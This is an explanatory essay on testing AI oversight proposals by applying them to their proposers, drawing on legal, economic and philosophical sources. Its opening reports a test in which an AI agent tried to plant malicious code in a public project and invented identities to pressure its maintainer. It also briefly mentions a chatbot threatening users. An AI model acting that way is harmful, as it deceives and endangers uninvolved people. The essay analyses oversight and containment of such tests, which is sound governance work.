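# Self-application as a test of AI oversight proposals

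## What does it mean to apply an AI oversight proposal to its proposers?

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, was running an exercise in which AI agents (models that use software tools to work through a task in many steps) had to solve a security challenge on a simulated network. Some of the agents also acted against real people and organisations on the internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), one agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented online identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

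Some AI governance proposals would require companies to run tests of this kind before releasing a powerful model. If a test can itself cause an agent to target strangers, what, if anything, does that show about compulsory testing?

Self-application means applying an oversight proposal to the people or institution that propose or enforce it. "Proposer" here includes anyone who advocates, writes or enforces a rule, whether a legislature, a company, a testing body or a lone researcher. As everyday cases show, a proposer's failure to follow a rule only sometimes suggests a problem with the rule itself. A doctor who smokes is still right about smoking, but when a tax inspector gets his own return wrong, the fault may lie in the form.

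### What the proposals demand

Most oversight proposals are aimed at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Six kinds come up again and again.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what safeguards it then applies. METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies that had published one. Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company must add protections, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon. Eight state conditions under which they would halt development. Companies wrote the early frameworks voluntarily, but California and New York have since made them mandatory for large developers.

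Testing before release means checking a model for dangerous abilities before the public gets it. In June 2026, the White House opted for voluntary government review, as Fortune (2026) reported. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, welcomed the executive order in *FLI President on the White House Executive Order* (2026) but added that "voluntary frameworks are not enough".

Incident reporting requires a developer to tell an authority about a serious failure within a fixed time. California allows 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect at the start of 2027, allows 72 hours.

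Outside audit brings in a third party to check the developer's work. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a July 2026 bill that has not become law, would require large developers to hire an auditor every year to check whether they follow their own frameworks. Neither the developer nor the auditor could hold a financial interest in the other. Six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, accepted outside audit in principle when they signed a White House accord in September 2026. Mascellino (2026) points out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no legal requirement. President Trump told reporters that AI firms should police themselves.

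Transparency duties require a developer to publish facts about a model when releasing it, such as its intended uses, the results of risk assessments and outside testers' role in them.

Proposals to limit the pace of development go furthest. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, one of the leading developers, called for companies to advance their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, however, Karpf (2026) objected that Amodei's company is currently winning the race he wants to slow, and asked whether the industry should regulate itself at all.

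The proposers vary, and many of them hold more than one role. METR devised safety frameworks, studies them, and receives access to models from companies it has worked with, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A company that proposes a rule for its industry will normally fall under that rule, but a legislature often will not fall under the laws it proposes. The RAISE Act places its duties on a "person", which it defines to include individuals, firms and "any other nongovernmental organization", so it does not cover the state itself. The act also exempts New York's universities where they do academic research on AI. Exemptions like these free a class of actors, often the rule-maker, from a rule or its penalties. Applying a law to its proposers therefore starts with reading its definitions.

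An evaluator is a body that tests AI models for dangerous abilities or behaviour. It may be part of the developer or an outside body, such as AISI or METR. Internal use is a developer's own use of its models, for example to write code or run experiments, and includes the use of models it never releases. A rule that applies only from release does not cover internal use, which is why New York separately requires large developers to submit a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from such use, normally every three months.

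A blocking classifier is a filter that reads a model's inputs and outputs and stops dangerous exchanges, such as requests for working attack code. Customers get the model with the filter on. Evaluators often want it off, because otherwise they are testing the filter as well as the model, and a dangerous model could look harmless. AISI had deliberately switched off the developers' classifiers that block hacking and left the internet connection open.

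### Four forms of the test

Arguments about hypocrisy in AI policy often go wrong because the two sides mean different things by "let them try their own rule."

A principle passes the consistency test if it meets its own standard, regardless of anyone's conduct. For example, the principle that no one should rely on a claim about AI safety until an outsider has verified it is itself a claim about AI safety. If no outsider has verified it, its advocates should either have it verified or explain why the principle should cover claims about models but not claims about policy.

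A proposer passes the compliance test if it does what its rule requires of others, which can be determined from dates, logs and records. Suppose a company tells lawmakers that every powerful model needs testing before anyone uses it, while its own engineers are already using an untested one. The company fails the test even if its principle is coherent.

The equal-assumptions test checks whether a rule still works if the overseer is as fallible and self-interested as the overseen. Designers of oversight tend to assume that companies will cut corners but inspectors won't. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) applies a similar test to a scheme for compulsory testing by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. Under the scheme, CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline the developer could go ahead anyway. The institute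 concludes that this testing gate "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". It is a real check if the agency is well staffed, but may be little more than a delay if, as is typical, the agency loses people to better-paid jobs and has four models waiting in the queue.

In a trial run, the proposer adopts the rule first to find out how burdensome it is and what defects it has. Anthropic has done something similar. The first step in Amodei's plan is to give outside evaluators ongoing access to a developer, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. He committed Anthropic to this unilaterally and called on governments to require it of the other companies. Two months later, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had begun working with such evaluators, and presented this and other voluntary steps as a demonstration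 of belief in the principles he wants in law. That is useful, but it mainly answers doubts about sincerity. A trial run has to produce findings, such as how much staff time the access took, what the lawyers held back, and which clause the company would now word differently.

### One reporting rule, four answers

A simple rule might require whoever runs a frontier model to report a serious incident to a public authority within 72 hours. How well the rule does depends on which test is used.

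The consistency test barely applies to a rule that requires incidents to be reported, because the rule is not itself an incident. One can still test the reason behind it. New York's legislators justify their version by the need to keep public authorities informed of emerging risks, and a report of an accident in a government laboratory would inform them just as well as a report from a company. The bare rule covers both cases, since it binds "whoever runs" a model. A version that binds only companies needs a further argument, perhaps that the state already has other ways to learn of its own accidents.

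The result of the test depends on who proposes the rule. Suppose a ministry backs a rule requiring prompt reporting of AI incidents, but takes three weeks to tell the regulator that one of its own AI agents leaked files. The ministry fails, whether or not the rule is a good one. A ministry that has never had an incident passes, but its clean record is no evidence that it would report one promptly. Many proposers appear to pass only because they have never had to follow the rule.

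For the equal-assumptions test, suppose that the office receiving the reports is as short of staff and as keen to avoid embarrassment as the companies that send them. Under the RAISE Act, the office must review developers' reports, may review reports from the public, and may pass reports on to other agencies. The reports are exempt from disclosure under the state's public-records law, and from 2028 the office will publish an annual summary with the incidents anonymised and aggregated. A large developer that fails to report an incident faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that, but the act's section on violations sets no penalty for an office that leaves a report unread. Under these assumptions, the rule would still produce written records of incidents, which has some value, but outsiders would find it hard to tell whether anybody had acted on them.

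A trial run can also show what a definition leaves out. Suppose AISI had applied New York's definition of a "critical safety incident" to its own July incident. The definition has four branches. Two cover unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and loss of control of a model, but only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. A third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, which the act sets at more than fifty people dead or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its own developer to get round the developer's controls. An agent that deceives a stranger and hurts nobody seems to fit none of these. The FRONTIER Act does not require death or injury for loss of control, so the same incident would probably count under it. Both texts also put the duty to report on the model's developer, so an evaluator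 that had let the agent loose would not have to report it.

Someone who had lived with such a rule for a few months would learn that meeting the 72-hour deadline is easier than deciding which incidents to report. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that the United States passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022 and four years later still had not settled on a definition of a reportable incident.

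### Robustness

The equal-assumptions test rests on the idea of robustness, a term from political economy. A rule's robustness is how far it achieves its aim when those under it are fallible, self-interested and under pressure. Tarko (2021), in *Self-Governance, Robust Political Economy, and the Reform of Public Administration*, describes robust institutions as ones that work well "even under weak assumptions about decision-makers' knowledge and benevolence". Tarko applies the idea to US federal regulators, so the decision-makers include officials as well as firms.

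Small changes in wording can make a rule more or less robust. If the 72 hours began only when a company determined that an incident had occurred, a company with something to hide could delay that determination. New York guards against this by also starting the clock once the developer has learned enough to support a "reasonable belief" that an incident has happened. This version relies less on goodwill and adds almost no burden for an honest company. Other safeguards are more burdensome, because a rule strict enough to constrain a careless developer also takes discretion away from a careful one.

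A rule's robustness is separate from its proposer's record of following it. A conscientious proposer can fully comply with a weak rule because it is conscientious, and a careless one can break a rule that would have worked well on everyone else.

### What a failure can show

Logic textbooks treat "you do it too" (*tu quoque*) as a fallacy because a speaker's behaviour has no bearing on whether the speaker's claim is true. Aikin (2008), in *Tu Quoque Arguments and the Significance of Hypocrisy*, accepts this for the textbook cases but argues that many charges of hypocrisy are indirectly relevant. Some cast doubt on the speaker's authority because the speaker seems insincere or ignorant of the subject. Others present the speaker's lapse as evidence that the proposal is unworkable.

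If an AI oversight proposal fails when applied to its proposer, the proposer may be insincere or incapable, or the rule may be defective. "Defective" is slightly broader than Aikin's "impracticable", since a rule can be easy to follow and still fail to achieve its purpose, as the New York definition seems to with AISI's incident.

A proposer may fail its own rule because it is insincere, because it lacks the capacity to comply, or because the rule is defective. Insincerity is the most likely explanation when compliance would have been easy and the proposer hid the lapse. If the proposer made a real effort and similar bodies managed the same task, it probably lacks the skill or the staff. When several willing and competent bodies have failed, the rule is the more likely cause. The rule needs rewriting only if it is defective. If the proposer was insincere, its assurances deserve less trust,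 but its arguments should still be judged on their merits. Incapacity matters most when the proposer will also enforce the rule, because even a sound testing law is hazardous if the tester cannot contain its tests.

Insincerity is a poor explanation for the incident, because AISI caught the problem through its own security monitoring, shut the runs down within about an hour and published an account. Incapacity is a better explanation, at least in part. AISI admits that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as newer ones grew more capable. But it also describes its settings as common practice among evaluators, which shifts some of the blame from AISI to the field as a whole. A law that required testing but not containment would leave the same gap in every laboratory it covered. The incident is a weak argument against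 testing itself, since the tests revealed behaviour that AISI had not seen so clearly before, but a much better argument for putting duties on the testers.

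## Why might a rule be better if its authors must live under it?

AISI's incident showed that laws that put duties on AI developers may put none on the people who test their models. Many people hold a broader view, that any rule improves when its authors have to live under it. The view is much older than AI. Luban, in *Natural Law as Professional Ethics*, traces the phrase "the rule of law" to Plato's *Laws*, in which a speaker claims that the gods smile only on a city whose rulers are "slaves of the law". The view is a claim about effects, whereas whether a principle contradicts itself is a matter of logic. Its defenders disagree about what produces those effects, and some of their arguments support only a weaker conclusion, such as that officials should follow their own procedures or that somebody should watch them.

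### Bearing the cost

In February 1788, opponents of the proposed US Constitution were warning that members of the House of Representatives would come from the class with the least sympathy for ordinary people. James Madison answered in *The Federalist 57* with five restraints on those members. (Scholars generally credit the essay to Madison, though Alexander Hamilton also claimed it.) Voters would tend to choose people of good character, and those people would feel some gratitude to the voters. Out of vanity, they would be attached to a system that honoured them, and they would know from frequent elections that they could lose their seats. Finally, they could make no law without its "full operation on themselves and their friends".

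Making legislators live under their own laws is supposed to restrain them in two ways. Legislators who will pay a tax have a reason to keep it low, and sharing the burden also gives them what Madison calls a "sympathy of sentiments" with everyone else who pays. Neither works unless the law applies to legislators in practice and they cannot exempt themselves from it. Madison asked what would stop the House from passing laws that favoured its own members. His answer was the character of the whole system, the nature of just laws and, above all, the vigilance of the American people.

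This is the weakest step in his argument. He cites no clause that forbids legislators from exempting themselves, so he relies on voters to notice and object. That seems optimistic for a technical statute like the RAISE Act, because few voters will read its definition of a "person" closely enough to see that it leaves out the state.

In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that rules should bind the people who apply them as well as those who write them, and that nobody should have the power to grant exceptions. Under those conditions, he thought, the law is unlikely to prohibit much that anyone could reasonably want to do. He considered the Scottish Sabbath irksome but fairly innocuous because it restricted everybody, whereas sumptuary laws, which limited private luxuries, usually applied only to selected groups.

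Hayek allowed special rules for some classes of people and offered a test for judging them. If most people both inside and outside the class favour the distinction, it probably serves both groups. If only the insiders favour it, it is a privilege, and if only the outsiders do, it is discrimination. One could apply this test to New York's exemption for academic research by asking both universities and AI companies whether they favour it.

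Some of Hayek's other assumptions fit AI less well. He relied on lawmakers not knowing whom their rules would affect. But there are so few frontier developers that anyone drafting a law for them can work out which company each clause will hurt. Hayek was also thinking mainly of prohibitions, whereas most AI oversight requires people to do something, such as test a model or report an accident. He accepted positive duties where a person's own actions had created the need for them. That principle would favour placing a duty on whoever trains or tests a dangerous model, rather than on companies alone.

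A more general objection is that a rule that applies equally to everyone can still burden its author very little. Hayek conceded that a fanatical religious group may impose restrictions that its own members are pleased to observe. He thought religion was almost the only such case, which is hard to believe. A government that trains no frontier models can readily apply a law on training them to itself. A company with a large safety staff can support a testing rule that would force a smaller rival to hire one. Karpf's complaint about Amodei is similar, since the leader of a race may mind a general slowdown less than the companies trying to catch up.

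Much depends on the author's share. Suppose a rule costs those under it $100 million a year in total and prevents $150 million of harm, so it is worth having.

- An author who bears a thousandth of the cost and would have suffered a thousandth of the harm gains $50,000 and supports the rule.
- An author who bears none of the cost would support it even if the total cost were $1 billion.
- An author who bears a fifth of the cost but would have suffered only a thousandth of the harm loses almost $20 million, and opposes it.

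Madison worried about oppressive laws, and making lawmakers live under their own laws helps prevent those. But AI oversight can also fail by being too lenient. An author who bears most of a rule's burden while strangers bear most of the risk has a strong reason to make the rule lenient, and a large AI company is in roughly that position. Living under a rule therefore gives its author the right incentive only when the author's share of the burden is close to their share of the benefit.

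### Keeping to the declared rule

In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the legal philosopher Lon Fuller described eight ways to fail to make law. For example, a ruler can keep the rules secret, apply them to past actions, make them unclear or contradictory, demand the impossible, or change the rules too often. Another failure is a lack of "congruence between official action and declared rule", where the authorities announce one thing and do another.

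Congruence matters because people plan around rules. Hayek, in *The Road to Serfdom*, had already described the rule of law as government "bound by rules fixed and announced beforehand". Once officials depart from the announced rule, a sensible person plans around how the officials behave instead. In his revised edition of 1969, Fuller extended the point to cases that no written rule covers. Even there, he argued, a government must respect the "justified expectations" that its past conduct has created. For example, a regulator might spend a year accepting incident reports two days late without comment, then fine one company for being a day late. The statute may well permit the fine, but the companies had good reason to think the deadline was flexible.

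This argument is narrower than Madison's. A law that binds only companies can be congruent if officials enforce it exactly as written. Fuller's principle would require New York's officials to carry out their own duties under the RAISE Act, but it is no reason to make the state report its own accidents.

The argument may also be wrong as a prediction about behaviour. Fuller headed one section "Legality as a Condition of Efficacy", but a company facing a heavy fine may comply whatever it thinks of the office that collects the reports. Officials might win more cooperation by setting an example. Researchers have tested this effect in experiments, but the argument from congruence does not depend on it.

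### Assuming the same motives

Fuller set a standard for officials. In *The Reason of Rules* (1985), the economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan asked what to expect from officials who don't particularly want to meet it. They complained that their colleagues studied market failures in detail and then left the remedy to a government of "moral superpersons".

Symmetry is the proposal that analysts should make the same assumptions about human motives in every institution. If they compare self-regulation by selfish companies with regulation by public-spirited inspectors, the inspectors will come out ahead, but nobody can tell whether inspection or the kinder assumption made the difference. Tilley, Brennan and Munger (2025), in *Behavioral symmetry*, quote the broadcaster Alistair Cooke's plainer version, that politicians are "no different than the rest of us".

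Symmetry alone is consistent with assuming that everybody is decent, so Brennan and Buchanan's chapter on modelling the individual argues separately for assuming self-interest. They compare designing institutions to hiring a builder. The customer picks someone with a good reputation and probably expects honest work, but still has a lawyer draft the contract as if the builder were a rogue, because that is when the contract will matter.

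They also have a mathematical argument. Suppose half of all monopolists charge the price that maximises profit, while the other half, out of public spirit, charge the competitive price. If demand follows a straight line, the loss to society grows with the square of the shortfall in output:

loss = k × (competitive output − actual output)²

where k is a constant that depends on the slope of demand. If a profit-maximising monopolist causes a loss of 100, an imaginary average monopolist, halfway between the two types, causes a loss of 25. The true average loss is 50, since half the monopolists cause 100 and the rest cause none. Planning for average behaviour thus understates the damage by half. The same would hold for overseers wherever the harm rises faster than the lapse. An inspectorate that misses a few warnings may do little damage, while one that misses most of them could let through a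 disaster that many years of good work would not offset.

Brennan and Buchanan add that power attracts people who want to use it, much as an auctioned monopoly tends to go to the bidder who would exploit it most. They also admit that their model "is not innocent". A rule strict enough to restrain a bad official will sometimes stop a good one. For example, a ban on budget deficits can prevent a far-sighted government from stabilizing the economy.

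That admission is serious for AI because there are two parties to distrust. People who distrust the regulator have reason to give it less discretion, but if they also distrust developers, they have reason to give it more. The mathematics applies to both, since a reckless developer can also do far more harm than an average one. Symmetry therefore cannot settle how much power a testing agency should have. It does rule out designs that work only if the agency is wiser and more honest than the companies, which are not robust in Tarko's sense. Overseers also don't have to obey the same rule as developers. A spending limit or a right of appeal might restrain a testing agency better than a duty to publish a safety framework.

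### Who restrains the overseer?

If overseers need restraint, someone has to restrain them, and symmetry gives no reason to trust that person either. Leonid Hurwicz took up this problem in his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007). He shared the economics prize for work on mechanism design, the study of rules that lead self-interested people to a chosen result.

Hurwicz distinguished the game that a rule-maker wants people to play from the "true game", which includes every move they could actually make, legal or illegal. In a strict version of successful enforcement, each player finds every illegal move less attractive than some legal one. Hurwicz was answering economists who thought that a Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone, needs no enforcement. The definition of that equilibrium covers only the moves that the rules allow. For instance,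 an audit contract could give the auditor no reason to switch to another permitted method and still leave it profitable to invent the results.

Enforcing a rule requires guards, and those guards need guards of their own. Hurwicz noted that "an infinity of guardians is not usually available", and he thought the chain could end in several ways.

Some devices need no guard, such as spikes that slash the tyres of drivers who leave a car park by the wrong exit. Cutting the internet connection during a dangerous AI test would similarly remove the need for a guard, although AISI's incident showed that somebody still has to decide to cut it. Hurwicz also described "intervenors", people whose own ethics rule out corruption and who have enough power or standing to discourage it in others. He thought such people existed but were rare.

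Voters can end the chain by removing officials who tolerate bad enforcement, but only if they know about it. That is harder where incident reports are confidential, as in New York. Officials' ambition can also end the chain. Hurwicz described an agency whose members took bribes and passed a share to their supervisors, who passed a share further up. Senior judicial officials broke up the scheme with a sting operation that also advanced their own careers.

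His last device comes closest to self-application. The first guard watches the treasure and the third guard, the second watches the first, and the third watches the second, so every guard is watched. An AI version might have an auditor check a developer, an agency check the auditor, and the developer publish what it saw of the agency's tests.

In Hurwicz's account, a circle of guards who watch one another works if being watched makes people truthful, but whether it does is most of the question. Guards who can all see one another can also strike a bargain, and his bribery case shows how a chain of supervisors may do this. The remedy in that case came from officials who took no part in the payments and had something to gain by exposing them. Hurwicz concluded only that enforcement is "not always impossible". He suggested that Prohibition, which nobody ever enforced effectively, may show that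 some rules cannot work in a given society.

### Learning by using AI

An honest, well-supervised author can still write a bad rule out of ignorance. In *Regulatory insights from governmental uses of AI*, Catherine Sharkey (2025) argues that US federal agencies can learn how to regulate AI from their own experience researching, buying, using and developing it. In her account, this experience can help an agency see why a market needs regulation, for example because sellers know much more than buyers or because outsiders bear the harm. It can also help the agency judge whether it knows enough to act or is waiting too long. Private developers can also learn from an agency's own practice which uses are appropriate.

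The agencies have plenty of experience with AI to draw on. In *United States*, a chapter on automated decisions in government, Sharkey and Barrena Hyneman (2026) report 2,133 uses of AI at 41 federal agencies in a December 2024 inventory. A 2020 survey had found 157. The two counts are not strictly comparable, but use has clearly grown. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, uses AI to predict which investment advisers are breaking the law. The Food and Drug Administration uses it to look for risks in reports of drug side effects.

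The argument is weakest when it moves from this experience to the rules in question. A financial regulator that uses a fraud predictor may learn a lot about false alarms and about how little a supplier will disclose. It learns much less about how to test whether a frontier model can help with biological weapons, or how long a developer needs to investigate an escaped agent. The experience may also be out of date. *The AI Adoption Gap* argues that the US government is falling behind the private sector in adopting AI, and that civilian agencies are especially slow.

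Using a technology is also different from obeying a rule about it. An agency that uses a chatbot without filing incident reports learns what the chatbot can do, but not how burdensome a reporting duty is. To learn that, it would have to take on the duty itself, as in a trial run.

Sharkey also claims that government use can make the regulator more credible, because companies gain confidence in the "stability and effectiveness" of its rules. Stability and effectiveness need separate tests.

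Recent American history is discouraging about the stability of such rules. By April 2025, four months after the date of the inventory, a new administration had revoked both the main executive order on safe AI and the memorandum on agencies' own use of it, even though the government was using AI in thousands of ways. Some of the rules for agencies survived, as Sharkey and Barrena Hyneman show. Agencies kept their chief AI officers and still had to report their uses of AI, and the new memorandum kept the old one's definition of AI. Sharkey could fairly count that in her favour. But a company deciding whether to invest in compliance wants to know whether the rules for companies will last, and an election can change those however much AI the government uses.

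Effectiveness depends on how well the government uses AI. *AI's Promise and Peril for the U.S. Government* (Engstrom, Ho and colleagues, 2020), a brief that Sharkey co-wrote, called federal AI "uneven at best" and perhaps dangerous at worst. *The Automated State* (Engstrom, 2024) described critics as increasingly anxious about government use of AI because of error, bias and the difficulty of overseeing systems that agencies buy from contractors. An agency that misuses AI in public gives companies a reason to doubt its competence as a regulator.

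Companies also have to be able to see how the government performs. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* found that official documents give only limited information about how such tools may affect decisions. A government that uses AI can also have a conflict of interest. Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* describes the United States, and increasingly the United Kingdom, as responding to AI as "customers and business partners". A regulator that depends on a company's model may hesitate to order its withdrawal, which might reassure the company for a different reason than the one Sharkey has in mind.

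Her claim that use *can* improve credibility is plausible. Such an improvement seems to require uses that go well, that outsiders can inspect, and that do not leave the agency dependent on the companies it regulates.

### What each argument predicts

If Madison and Hayek are right about incentives, rules that exempt their authors should be more burdensome than similar rules that don't, and authors who become subject to an existing rule should soon try to soften it or get an exemption. Neither effect should appear where complying is almost no burden to the author. Companies should also tend to write lenient rules for themselves, particularly where outsiders bear most of the risk.

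If Fuller is right, companies will rely less on a rule, and perhaps comply less, when officials miss their own deadlines or waive requirements for favoured firms. Leaving the government out of a law should not have this effect by itself. If companies resented the omission and complied less because of it, congruence would not explain why.

If Brennan and Buchanan's assumptions hold, oversight that relies on the overseer's discretion is likely to look adequate in ordinary years but fail badly when the agency is short of staff or under political pressure, with a few bad episodes causing most of the damage. Hurwicz's analysis implies that an overseer's misconduct is likely to be exposed and stopped mainly where someone outside the arrangement has both the power and a reason to intervene. Adding another watcher will probably change little if every watcher shares in the benefits.

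If Sharkey is right, agencies with direct experience of AI will write rules with fewer unworkable clauses and correct their mistakes sooner. If obeying a rule teaches an agency more than using the technology does, the improvement should be greatest when the agency follows the rule itself before imposing it on others. Companies' confidence in a regulator should also rise after it has used AI well in public and fall after a visible failure.

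## Can an oversight principle be refuted by its own standard?

A contradiction can refute a principle before anyone has tried to follow it. The textbook example is the verification principle of the logical positivists, a movement centred on Vienna in the 1920s and 1930s. Under this principle, a statement is meaningful only if observation could in principle verify it or if it is analytic, that is, true or false purely because of what its words mean ("all bachelors are unmarried"). The positivists used the principle to dismiss most of metaphysics as meaningless.

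The principle does not seem to be analytic, since the ordinary meaning of "meaningful" doesn't involve observation. No observation could verify it either. So if the principle is true, it is meaningless, and a meaningless sentence can't be true.

This shows only that one universal claim about meaning fails, not that any particular piece of metaphysics makes sense or that scientists should care less about observation. The positivists can also avoid this objection by treating the principle as a definition, as A. J. Ayer, who had popularised it in English, eventually did. Such a definition is in effect a proposal for how to use the word "meaningful". A proposal is neither true nor false, so it cannot refute itself, but a metaphysician is free to reject it.

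Most oversight principles are proposals. "Test every model before release," for example, is an instruction, so it cannot be false. It can still defeat itself if every available action, including doing nothing, would violate it.

### Precaution against precaution

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) and again in *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made this charge against the precautionary principle, the idea that regulators should act against a possible danger without waiting for proof. He objected to a strong version that requires regulation whenever there is a scientifically plausible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost high. He did not object to weak versions, such as the one in the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious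 damage.

Regulation creates risks too. Slow approval of new drugs protects patients from bad ones but also deprives them of good ones. When the US Environmental Protection Agency tried to ban asbestos, some of the likely substitutes were known to cause cancer. A tighter limit on arsenic in drinking water might close some local water systems and send their customers to private wells with more arsenic. In each case the strong principle both requires and forbids the regulation, because either choice carries a risk. Sunstein therefore objected that the principle "leads in no direction at all", rather than that it was too strict. He said people fail to notice this because they look at one risk at a time.

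The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this the dilemma objection, which holds that the weak version of the precautionary principle is too obvious to be worth stating and the strong version is incoherent. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, he defends precaution but concedes that several earlier defences fail. One of them applies the principle only to dangers that pass a minimum threshold of evidence, and it fails because the harm done by a precaution can pass that threshold too.

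Steel answers by building each version of the principle from three parts: a harm condition (how bad the outcome must be), a knowledge condition (how good the evidence must be) and a recommended precaution. He also adds two constraints, described in the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his book. Consistency requires that the same version, with the same harm and knowledge conditions, not also recommend against the precaution. Efficiency requires choosing a cheaper precaution over a more expensive one.

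Strong precaution can leave a regulator with no permissible option. Suppose a rule requires every powerful AI model to undergo a test of its hacking ability before release. Strong precaution forbids releasing the model untested, because it might help someone carry out a serious attack. It also forbids testing the model, because AISI's agents targeted real people during a test. And it forbids keeping the model locked away, because that might leave defenders without a tool for finding software flaws before criminals do.

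A version built Steel's way might use these parts:

- Harm condition: an attack that kills many people or shuts down a country's power grid.
- Knowledge condition: a scientifically credible way for this to happen.
- Precaution: a test before release, on a network with no connection to the internet.

Suppose that an untested release meets both conditions. The regulator must then apply the same conditions to the test. An agent on a sealed network has no credible route to the power grid, so the principle does not recommend against the test, and this version is consistent. If the test left the internet connection open, as AISI's did, the principle might recommend against it too, because the more capable the model, the closer an open test comes to being as dangerous as a release. Efficiency would also favour the sealed test over a permanent ban, provided the sealed test would reveal the danger.

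Applying the rule to itself helps whoever drafts it, because this identifies containment as the clause that keeps the rule from condemning itself. But the result depends heavily on what counts as a catastrophe under the harm condition. Steel counts climate change as a potential catastrophe, but not a carbon tax that cut global output by 1% to 3.5% by 2050. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews article objects that he never says what makes something a catastrophe, and a drafter could pick a definition to get the answer he wanted. Steel has shown that a precautionary rule need not forbid itself, but not that it is a good rule, and there may be a deeper limit. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* proves impossibility results for two plausible formulations, which make it hard to combine precaution with any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods.

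### Methods that recommend themselves

A principle can also pass its own test too easily. In *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971), the philosopher David Lewis considered methods for forming beliefs from evidence. One can use such a method to estimate how accurate various methods are, including itself. Lewis called a method immodest if, by its own estimates, it is at least as accurate as any rival. He borrowed the example of a fortune-teller who looks into her crystal ball to check whether crystal-gazing is reliable and sees the answer "Yes", and he concluded that immodesty is "too easy to come by".

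He did think it was necessary. Someone who trusts a method that rates a rival more highly ought to take its advice and switch, so trust in such a method can't last. But self-approval does little to separate good methods from bad ones, as Lewis found with a family of methods that estimate how likely the next case is to be of a given kind:

estimate = (cases of that kind so far + λ/k) / (all cases so far + λ)

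Here k is the number of kinds, and λ (lambda) measures caution. Suppose the only kinds are "safe" and "unsafe", and a developer has made one release, which was safe. With λ = 2, the chance that the next release will be safe is (1 + 1)/(1 + 2), or 67%. With λ = 0, it is 100%.

Lewis calculated that, for any sample, exactly one method in the family is immodest. When every case so far has been alike, that method is λ = 0, which reaches certainty after a single case. A critic soon argued that Lewis's equations were wrong and that, once corrected, they make every method in the family immodest. The test therefore selects a reckless method in such cases or, if the critic is right, rules out no method at all.

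A company's safety framework may include a procedure for judging whether the framework is adequate. If the same staff use the same thresholds to judge the framework as they do to apply it, a favourable verdict is very weak evidence that the framework is adequate.

A principle may fail its own standard, but exempting it from that standard looks rigged. Adam Elga discussed this problem in a chapter of Feldman and Warfield's *Disagreement* (2010). Many philosophers hold that if a friend whose judgment you respect disagrees with you, you should move at least a little towards the friend's view. But people disagree about that principle too, so anyone who holds it must start to give it up when they meet an opponent of it whose judgment they respect.

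Elga thought this was fatal to the unrestricted principle and proposed exempting disagreements about disagreement. He defended the exemption by imagining that the magazine *Consumer Reports* rated other consumer magazines as well as toasters. If it tells readers to buy toaster X, it can't also tell them to trust a rival that recommends only toaster Y. It has to rank itself first to avoid contradicting its own advice. He argued that the same holds for any fundamental method, meaning one that no other method governs or evaluates. The exemption follows from a constraint on all such methods, so it is not special pleading.

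Philosophers still dispute this. Blessenohl argues in *Self-Exempting Conciliationism is Arbitrary* that neither Elga's defence nor a later one succeeds. Even if Elga is right, someone proposing an AI oversight rule can rarely use his defence, because oversight rules are not fundamental. A court can review a testing agency, and a second auditor can check the first, without contradiction.

An exemption from an oversight rule needs a justification that its proposer would accept from anyone else. Suppose a testing body publishes its results but withholds the questions it uses to probe a model's knowledge of biological weapons, because publishing them would help an attacker. The exemption is principled if the body lets companies withhold similar material for the same reason, but ad hoc if it insists that they publish theirs.

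### Waiting for evidence

In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill and said that regulation had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". The same year, seventeen researchers led by Rishi Bommasani argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* that governments should have strong evidence of the risks before they adopt "highly committal" policy.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that the evidence now available is skewed. Companies hold much of it and have little reason to release it. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and Microsoft never published a report explaining why. Harms that are hard to measure also get less study. And a clean record can mislead: the space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times before it exploded in 1986. (Nine successes out of nine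 is just the sort of sample that λ = 0 turns into certainty.)

Their main argument distinguishes two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process regulation governs how they go about it, like a rule requiring nutrition labels. In AI, process regulation would include registering models, documenting risks and reporting incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can be a reason to postpone a ban, but argue that it is a reason to adopt a reporting duty, since the reports would supply the missing evidence.

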